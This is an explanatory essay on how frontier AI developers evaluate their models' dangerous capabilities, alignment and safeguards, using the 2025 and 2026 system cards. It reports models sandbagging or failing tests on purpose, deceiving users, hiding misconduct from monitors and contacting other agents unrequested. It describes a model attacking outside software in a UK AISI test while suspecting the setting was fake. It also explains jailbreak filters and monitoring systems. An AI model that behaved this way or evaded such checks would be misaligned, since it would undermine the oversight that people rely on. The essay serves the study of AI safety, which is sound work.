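# Can AI Developers Keep People Safe from Their Own Models? The Evidence from Their Safety Evaluations

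## What safety evaluations are and why trust in developers turns on them

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a planned test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) run these tests during training, before release and sometimes afterwards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the best known of these. They publish many of the results and cite them when they tell customers, governments and the public that a model is safe enough to use.

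Developers test their models to find out how they will behave. A frontier model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Engineers can infer only a little of that behaviour from the numbers. Outsiders know even less, and rely mostly on the developer's test results to judge whether a new model could help a terrorist or would lie to its user. The quality of the tests therefore affects both whether developers can keep people safe from their models and whether they can show that they do.

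### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of whether it would. The biology tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Specialists wrote questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order materials online.

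An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against what its developers and users intend. For the locksmith, this would mean testing whether she would steal if the owner left her alone with the vault open. Anthropic's alignment assessments compare the behaviour of its model Claude with the principles in a published document, the Constitution, according to *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of former safety targets. Anthropic's researchers also deliberately build models that misbehave, to test whether the assessment detects them. By October 2026 they had done less of this than they had planned.

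A safeguard is a measure outside the model's own skills that limits harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a safeguard evaluation tests whether it works. Anthropic pays members of the public to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the filters on its models. In 2026 it built an automated attacker and tested it on the same eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons filters that people had faced. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. An attacker this strong makes the next test of the filters harder to pass, but the result does not show how many weaknesses both the people and the attacker missed.

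### Elicitation, thresholds, system cards and safety cases

A test can understate what a model can do if the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work in steps. Repeated tries alone can raise the chance of success. A model that solves a problem in 30 per cent of single tries has a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Repeated tries matter most when the user can recognise the right answer.

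In a record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists as an early lapse that some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including picking the best of several attempts and prompting the model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models as a result. OpenAI holds that any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them, because users may later find better methods.

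A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to such harm. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well if the model is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, announced the first model the company had placed at Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

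When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report describing the tests and their results. A safety case is more demanding because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Readers must be able to challenge each step from the test results to the conclusion. Developers mostly argue either that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm (an inability argument) or that safeguards stop a capable model from being used to do it (a safeguard argument).

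Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Aviation, carmaking and healthcare have used it since. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI version tends to begin too late, with tests on a finished model. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made at every stage of its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. They warn that without an account of those earlier stages, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

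Developers accept part of this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

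### From a test score to a release

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share a basic plan. The developer tests for a model's full capabilities during training, before release and afterwards, and sets conditions for halting if its protections fall short. The example below applies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood in April 2025, to Heron, a fictitious model with fictitious scores that OpenAI has trained and wants to release.

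A developer must first decide what to test. OpenAI closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to join this list. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, impossible to cause with older tools (those of 2021, for example), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. There must also be a test that tracks the risk closely, so a danger that nobody can yet measure well may not qualify. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for less mature cases, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance in tests. It removed persuasion from the framework entirely in 2025.

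Heron now takes the automated tests and scores 58 per cent on the biology questions, below the 70 per cent that OpenAI set in advance as the mark that would suggest a crossed threshold. (The real framework provides for such marks but contains no figures.) A tester then gives Heron ten attempts at each question, keeps the best, and gets 81 per cent. The higher score seems the better one to use, because OpenAI wants to approximate what a real adversary could extract. But someone still has to decide how many attempts a realistic adversary would make, which tools they would use and how many weeks they would work.

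Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The group considers the score, but its finding is what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The wording of the threshold makes judgment hard to avoid. For biology, High means that the model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021, and a percentage on a set of questions isn't enough to establish that.

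Suppose the group puts Heron at High. OpenAI can still release it with safeguards, and staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, covering how harm could come about, the protection against each type of harm, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. To address the risk from malicious users, staff may argue that Heron's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The group then recommends release, more testing, or different conditions of release. Its standard is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is again a matter of judgement. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than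 the rival.

The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the outcome. For a major release, OpenAI then publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning, with any redactions it thinks necessary. Outside testers examine Heron if OpenAI decides the release warrants it.

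Anthropic relies even less on pass marks set in advance. Its first policy matched levels of capability with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

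### The sceptical argument

So a safety claim depends on tests, and the tests depend on a series of choices that the developer makes. A sceptic about such claims can set out the case like this:

1. Developers' claims that their models are safe rest largely on evaluations.
2. The evaluations leave important risks untested.
3. The evaluations that developers do run fail to measure reliably.
4. The developer judges itself and gains from a favourable result.
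5. Nothing else makes up for these faults.

Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from developers' own documents. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release, in the risk areas it tracked, because its evaluations had shown the models' limitations. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, said that poor scores had for a while amounted to an implicit safety case, but that models were starting to score too well for that. On untested risks, sceptics can point to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties. It describes OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluating models beforehand.

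Some people who do the testing also doubt its reliability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that red-teaming (simulated attack by testers) and case-by-case audits still fall "woefully short" of systematic assessment. Developers also judge themselves. In one small example, Anthropic set the target for its contest between its automated attacker and the public, ran the comparison and declared the target met. Outside testing could correct for this, but in July 2026 it still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) reported questions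 about the evaluators' independence too.

The premises might support a weak conclusion, that developers cannot show that their models are safe, or a strong one, that they cannot keep people safe. These are easy to confuse, but the strong conclusion does not follow from the weak one. Even if its developer cannot show that it is safe, a model may do no serious harm because it lacks the ability, because its filters work better than anyone has measured, or through luck.

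The weak and strong conclusions depend on different meanings of "makes up for" in premise 5. For the weak conclusion, the sceptic must show that no other *evidence* fills the gaps the evaluations leave. For the strong one, the sceptic must show that there is serious harm to prevent and that no other *protection* prevents it. Premises 1 to 4 are about evidence and the people who judge it, so they cannot establish this on their own. Even the weak conclusion depends on how much proof one asks for. Someone who wants the assurance an airline passenger gets will reach it sooner than someone who only wants good reason to think a release will not make a catastrophe much more likely.

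### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the developers' approach usually grant that the tests are imperfect but challenge premise 5. They say evaluations are one layer of protection among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, describes "defense in depth" across a model's life, with sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale once the public has it.

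OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one of these layers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity surfacing. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system does not depend on an evaluation having predicted the misbehaviour.

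The case for layers rests partly on arithmetic. If three barriers each stop 90 of every 100 attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same attacks get past every barrier, that rises to 100 in 1,000. The case is therefore strongest when the layers work in different ways. In 2024, Anthropic planned protections of this kind, with checks on who gets access, filters that act while the model is answering, slower analysis afterwards, and a procedure for fixing newly found jailbreaks.

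Defenders also say that an imperfect test is still worth having because it can catch problems and change decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on larger models, partly because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be at the Critical threshold. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Developers can also allow for unreliable measurement by being cautious. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic found in early 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

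Developers do let outsiders take part in safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside groups that run their own evaluations, review the company's methods, or probe a model with expert tasks. OpenAI says it invites them to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. Despite its doubts about certification, UK AISI thinks independent tests give a useful snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls evaluations the best tool available for understanding the risks.

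If all this is right, it counts most directly against the strong conclusion, because a working barrier protects people whether or not anyone can prove that it works. Defenders need a further argument against the weak conclusion, since someone would have to estimate the figure of 90 attacks in 100, and a safeguard evaluation is the obvious way to do so. They can answer that experience in use also provides evidence. OpenAI says the evidence it could use to judge a safeguard includes the number of jailbreaks found in past releases and the time it took to fix a new one.

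## The 2025 reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, made the sceptics' case in detail in June 2025. After reading the test reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published with their newest models that spring, he concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. Many of the scores looked strong, but the companies seldom explained why those scores indicated safety. He also thought the companies put too little effort into elicitation and so underestimated their models' capabilities. Those models are long out of date, but the reports contain enough figures to check his objections one at a time.

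### o3

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* covers four biology tests. For some of them, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which rarely refuses requests. This version scored above 20 per cent on questions about each of the five stages of making a weapon. OpenAI thought this test was reaching saturation, the point at which its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

The other three tests include human scores for comparison. On 350 virology questions, every model beat the average human score of 40 per cent, including the older GPT-4o. On tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up only by working in a field, o3 beat the PhD experts' 80th-percentile score of 63 per cent, but not their consensus score of 80 per cent. It did worse on 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, on which nineteen PhD scientists had a median score of 42 per cent and a consensus score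 of 54 per cent. No version of o3 reached the consensus score, and only the helpful-only version with internet access scored at or above the median.

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed the experts on all three. This is right about virology and mostly wrong about laboratory procedures, and for tacit knowledge it depends on the choice of baseline. His main objection still holds. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at its High threshold, but had not reached it. It did not say what score on any of the four tests would have changed that conclusion. It also did not explain how a comparison with PhD scientists is relevant to a threshold about novices, given that a model that knows less than the median expert could still help a beginner a great deal.

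OpenAI's case on cyberattacks was stronger. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and o3 solved 59 per cent of the professional-level ones when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI judged this insufficient for High without saying what would suffice, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that another OpenAI system, Deep Research, had scored 70 per cent. OpenAI also built two simulated networks for o3 to attack. The easier one had a password in a plain text file, but o3 could not complete the attack even with hints. It succeeded only when testers gave it part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, got similar results when it tested o3, which solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Two networks are a small sample, but failures of this kind are better evidence about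 real attacks than a percentage with no stated pass mark.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public commitments. By May, Google had published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which compares the model's abilities with "critical capability levels", Google's term for capability thresholds. A model reaches the level for biology if it can give someone with few resources significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties.

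Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice questions on the assumption that the knowledge they cover is necessary for causing severe harm but not sufficient. A low score would therefore be reassuring, but a high score would not show whether the model could cause such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its predecessors on every set, and Google reported no human scores alongside its results. Any reassurance therefore had to come from open-ended questions, for which specialists judged the answers. Google summarised their verdict in one sentence, saying that the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through all the key bottlenecks. Stein-Perlman rightly objected that Google shared no details. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the model failed at most of the bottlenecks or at one.

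*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that followed, added better evidence. An outside team of specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers, used the model to draw up a plan, and had the plan graded for feasibility. They found the model's steps too general to enable a malicious actor, but Google still gave no scores.

The cyber results show why a missing pass mark matters. In May, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on Google's new benchmark, which crossed an "alert threshold" that Google sets below the critical level as an early warning. Stein-Perlman thought such low scores suggested that the model was not dangerous, but complained that Google had not said what would change its mind. In the later report, the model solved 6 of the 12, with 30 to 50 attempts at each. The May card doesn't give the number of attempts, so the rise may reflect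 a newer version of the model, more attempts, or both. Google went from saying that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges to saying that it struggled with "many", but kept the same conclusion.

Something similar happened with AI research. According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks where 1 stands for a good human-written solution. It then recalculated with METR's method, which credits a model with its best result over several attempts, and got 0.73. In the May card, Google argued that the model probably could not speed up AI research much, citing its "poor median performance". *Gemini 2.5* put the model's best runs at 50 to 125 per cent of the best human solutions and gave a new reason: Google had set its alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI to do well on short, self-contained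 tasks. That reason is sensible, but Google published it only after the model had beaten the human solutions on two tasks.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that Opus 4 needed its stricter protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), so it applied them. It released the smaller Sonnet 4 without them, so it had to show that Sonnet 4 lacked the dangerous capabilities that would require them.

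Anthropic distinguished rule-out tests, in which a low score is meant to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, from harder rule-in tests, in which a high score establishes that it has one. It published more of its pass marks than OpenAI or Google did. The main biology results were these:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a bioweapon, compared with a group that had only the internet | Up to 2.8 times the group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
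| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the ability out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |

Stein-Perlman called the marks in the first and last rows absurd. The first was impossible to reach, because the internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average and five times that is 125 per cent. With only 8 to 10 people in each group, it is also uncertain whether the models fell below the 2.8 mark. Anthropic gave the internet-only group's score as 25 per cent plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure was 20 per cent, the Opus 4 group scored 3.15 times as much and passed the mark. At 15 per cent, which is also within the range, the Sonnet 4 group would have reached it too. In the last row, a model could outdo PhD specialists on 26 of 33 questions and still count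 as below the threshold.

On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out mark of 0.50 and the rule-in mark of 0.80, a range in which Anthropic's own rules required additional evaluation. Anthropic observed that the model was below the rule-in mark, but only a score below the rule-out mark would support a claim that it lacked the capability. Separately, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as capable as the previous Sonnet, and every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. These two findings may well justify the decision, but Anthropic did not explain how it weighed them against the virology scores.

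Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but it named two kinds of test as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. The first kind involves breaking into several connected machines, and Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges. Stein-Perlman's criticism is fully justified for the second kind, which used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better on these than the previous Sonnet, which by his account had already got through two of the three. Anthropic did not test Sonnet 4 on them.

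### Why a failed test proves little

All three companies were making inability arguments, which have this form:

1. If the model could give dangerous help, it would score above the threshold on a good test.
2. The model scored below the threshold.
3. So the model cannot give dangerous help.

The argument is valid, but its weak point is the word "good" in the first premise. A model that breaks into a simulated server has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given the wrong tools, too little time or a poor prompt by the testers.

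Barnett and Thiergart (2024) generalised this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*: evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance. In the paper's example, a test of exploiting buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw), GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of them. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

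Stein-Perlman used the same case to criticize Meta, whose researchers had designed the test and concluded from low scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. He accepted that the models were not dangerous, but argued that Meta would have cleared a dangerous model by the same reasoning. He found a smaller gap at Anthropic, which scored one of its own models at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench where METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

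A model's failure under strong elicitation is still evidence that it lacks a skill, so the claim about upper bounds, taken literally, goes too far. Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and the model then fails their test. If weak elicitation would miss the skill 60 per cent of the time, that chance falls only to about 20 per cent. If strong elicitation would miss it 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But nobody knows the actual miss rate, so a developer making an inability argument has to give reasons for thinking it is low.

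A model might score 30 per cent on a set of hacking challenges with plain prompting, and 65 per cent once testers give it tools and let it try repeatedly. If the developer's threshold is 50 per cent, it should use the higher score, as with the fictitious Heron. Averaging the two would understate what the model can do. A developer that said it had meant the threshold for single attempts without tools would have to defend that choice, since real attackers have tools and can try again.

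That defence is sometimes valid. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, but scored 0.81 when graders counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would have no way of knowing which answer was right. This reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, because a hacker can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked.

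Suppose the better result had been 45 per cent. The model would be below the threshold on every test so far, but the developer still could not infer that its limit was below 50. Tools and repetition had already added 15 points, and another method might add five more. To support that conclusion, the developer would need evidence that extra effort no longer raised the score, for instance that several independent teams had tried and failed to improve it.

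Barnett and Thiergart accepted that testing could in principle determine the risk of people misusing a model. Testers would only have to find more of the model's abilities than attackers could. They have advantages that most attackers lack, such as helpful-only models and the ability to train a model further for the dangerous task. But these advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and testers may not be able to outdo a well-funded state. Barnett and Thiergart did not think that testing in 2024 met the conditions for determining the risk of misuse. They were more pessimistic about testing for the risk of a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester had discovered, or fail tests on purpose.

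They also doubted the safety margins that companies rely on. Google's alert thresholds are useful only if a model crosses them well before it becomes dangerous. If a single advance improved both the skill that triggers the alert and the dangerous skill, the alert would come too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold without, in Google's judgement, reaching the critical level, as it should under the scheme, but one such case does not show how wide the margin is.

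### What the companies could reply

Developers can reply that no single test was meant to be decisive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed all the results for o3, and Anthropic considered Sonnet 4's virology scores alongside a trial with human participants and the opinion of outside experts. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a pass mark for every test, because a pass mark can look rigorous and still be arbitrary. But it does not meet Stein-Perlman's request that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which they could do without setting pass marks.

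Secrecy is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic withheld some biology thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, but showed its complete assessment to its outside testers. It published nothing from the nuclear tests it ran with the US government. A detailed account of the steps at which a model fails to help build a weapon would be useful to people trying to build one, so some of the gap between scores and conclusions in biology may be unavoidable. The number of simulated networks that Opus 4 got through seems less likely to help an attacker.

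The companies' strongest reply is that they sometimes chose caution when the results were unclear. Opus 4 came in under the 2.8 mark, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out danger and added protections it called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Google responded to its cyber alert with more frequent testing and faster work on protections. OpenAI put a new biological-risk monitor on o3 although the model was officially below High. Such caution makes the quality of the tests less important, because a company that adds protections when it is unsure does not have to prove that the model is incapable. But this argument does not support the decision on Sonnet 4, which relied on Anthropic's claim that the model was incapable.

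### From inability to safeguards

Early in 2025 the researcher Buck Shlegeris told Transformer that inability arguments would fail over the following year. In biology they failed within about six months. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reported in June that OpenAI expected its coming models would probably reach High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* and *GPT-5* record that the company then treated both releases as High without "definitive evidence" that either had reached that level. When Stein-Perlman returned to the subject later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

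A company that accepts this has to make a safeguard argument. It must show that people cannot get dangerous help through its own service, and that they cannot steal the weights and run the model without filters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out both aims. The company needs evidence of how well its filters hold up against determined attackers and how well it guards its computers. Test scores for the model's knowledge of virology are of little use here.

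Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get biological information out of o3 and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI ran its blocking system on them, it caught 305, or 98.7 per cent. That is a good result for one conversation, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had the same 1.3 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company may ban the account long before then, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than this calculation assumes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not simulated attackers who adapt, and it relied on human monitoring to deal with them.

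Safeguard arguments therefore have the same weakness as arguments that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A successful jailbreak proves that a filter has a hole, but a failed attempt may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. However, a company can keep attacking its own filters after release and fix the holes it finds, whereas it cannot easily remove a skill from a model that people are already using.

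Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a full safety case. Google had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI had not explained what it meant by "filters". He was more worried about theft of the models' weights. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organised criminals, but its standard did not cover employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. He suspected that there were many such employees, and that an outsider might hack any of them. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could keep out. Some of the evidence is not public, because Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, without material that might help attackers or reveal company secrets.

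By 2026 Anthropic was using both kinds of argument for a single model. Its June 2026 system card covers one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has those safeguards lifted. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. A year earlier, it had argued that Sonnet 4 lacked a similar ability. Anthropic still makes an inability argument for the next level, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

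The tests behind such judgements have also changed. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials that measured how much the model helped people, one on virology procedures and one on a catastrophic biological scenario, alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, noted how heavily this conclusion depended on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Trials with people measure how much a model helps them more directly than multiple-choice questions do, but they are slow and expensive, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them to check the results.

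## What developers test and what they leave untested

The 2025 reports covered dangers the developers had decided to look for. The sceptic's second premise is that evaluations leave other important risks untested. A coverage gap is a risk, kind of user, situation or stage of use that no evaluation examines. Better elicitation cannot close such a gap, because even a thorough virology test will not show how a model treats a distressed teenager. But nobody can test for everything, and a gap matters only if serious harm could result from it.

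### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, shows how wide one developer's coverage had become. The table sorts OpenAI's main tests by risk. It also separates dangers that OpenAI mentions without describing a test from those its account of Astra does not mention.

| Risk | Tested | Mentioned, with no separate test | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
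| Biological weapons | Laboratory knowledge; tasks related to biological design | Other steps towards a novel weapon, such as laboratory automation | – |
| Chemical weapons | – | Ability to help make them, which OpenAI infers from the biology tests | – |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws, including in a browser and an operating system | Attacks on industrial controls and financial systems | – |
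| Loss of control | Getting round restrictions, deceiving users, hiding misconduct from monitors | Unrequested contact between agents working for the same user | – |
| Manipulation | Encouraging emotional reliance | – | Political persuasion, election interference |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Responses to under-18s and to people in mental distress | – | Responses to older people |

In biology, OpenAI now publishes an "indicative threshold" for every test, which it did not do for o3. OpenAI reports that Astra met three of the four thresholds for High, so the company treats the model as High. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a person. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's tests for this level. On one, which involved predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function,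 Astra scored 0.40 against a preliminary threshold of 0.60.

All four of these tests concern biological design. After a workshop with 25 specialists, OpenAI listed five bottlenecks at this level: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. The narrow coverage may not matter for a model working alone, because failure at design would stop the whole process. It matters more for a model assisting an expert, who may be able to do the design but need help with something else. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, covered some other skills, such as getting round biosecurity screening. The helpful-only version of Astra slightly beat the previous highest score on that test.

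OpenAI uses biology results to judge chemical risk on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. This matters little at the High level, because the company's High protections also cover chemistry. It could matter more at the Critical level, where a model might be able to help an expert with a new chemical weapon while still failing at protein design, and none of the listed tests would detect that ability.

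Under loss of control, OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements captures agents contacting other agents that work for the same user, which its staff had noticed happening. A test can also cover one route to a risk and miss another. OpenAI placed an easier, forbidden target beside some very hard hacking challenges, and Astra never attacked it, though OpenAI cautioned that this result covered only two planted services. UK AISI also set Astra hard hacking challenges, in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so UK AISI does not know whether it would attack real targets.

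Manipulation is the clearest case of a risk that others take seriously and OpenAI leaves largely untested before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, lists influence and manipulation as a form of malicious use alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also reports that in experiments AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human writing. OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release, which is defensible because an influence campaign depends on its audience and plays out over time. But this means the system card gives readers no evidence about manipulation when the model comes out.

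Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio test that OpenAI also uses. Anthropic ran an automated alignment assessment too, covering deception and cooperation with misuse, and rated the level of such behaviour in Mythos 5 as low. Shared tests make it easier to compare companies, but if every developer relies on the same few, they will all miss the same things.

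### Languages and users

OpenAI reports no results by language for Astra, but an inexpensive experiment suggests why they would be useful. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small open model from Meta 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model judged none of the 75 English answers unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers to translated requests (9.3 per cent).

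Gaikwad put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.13 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats the 375 answers as independent when they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The experiment shows that a model with a perfect score in English can still fail in other languages, but it cannot show how often a frontier model fails in Swahili.

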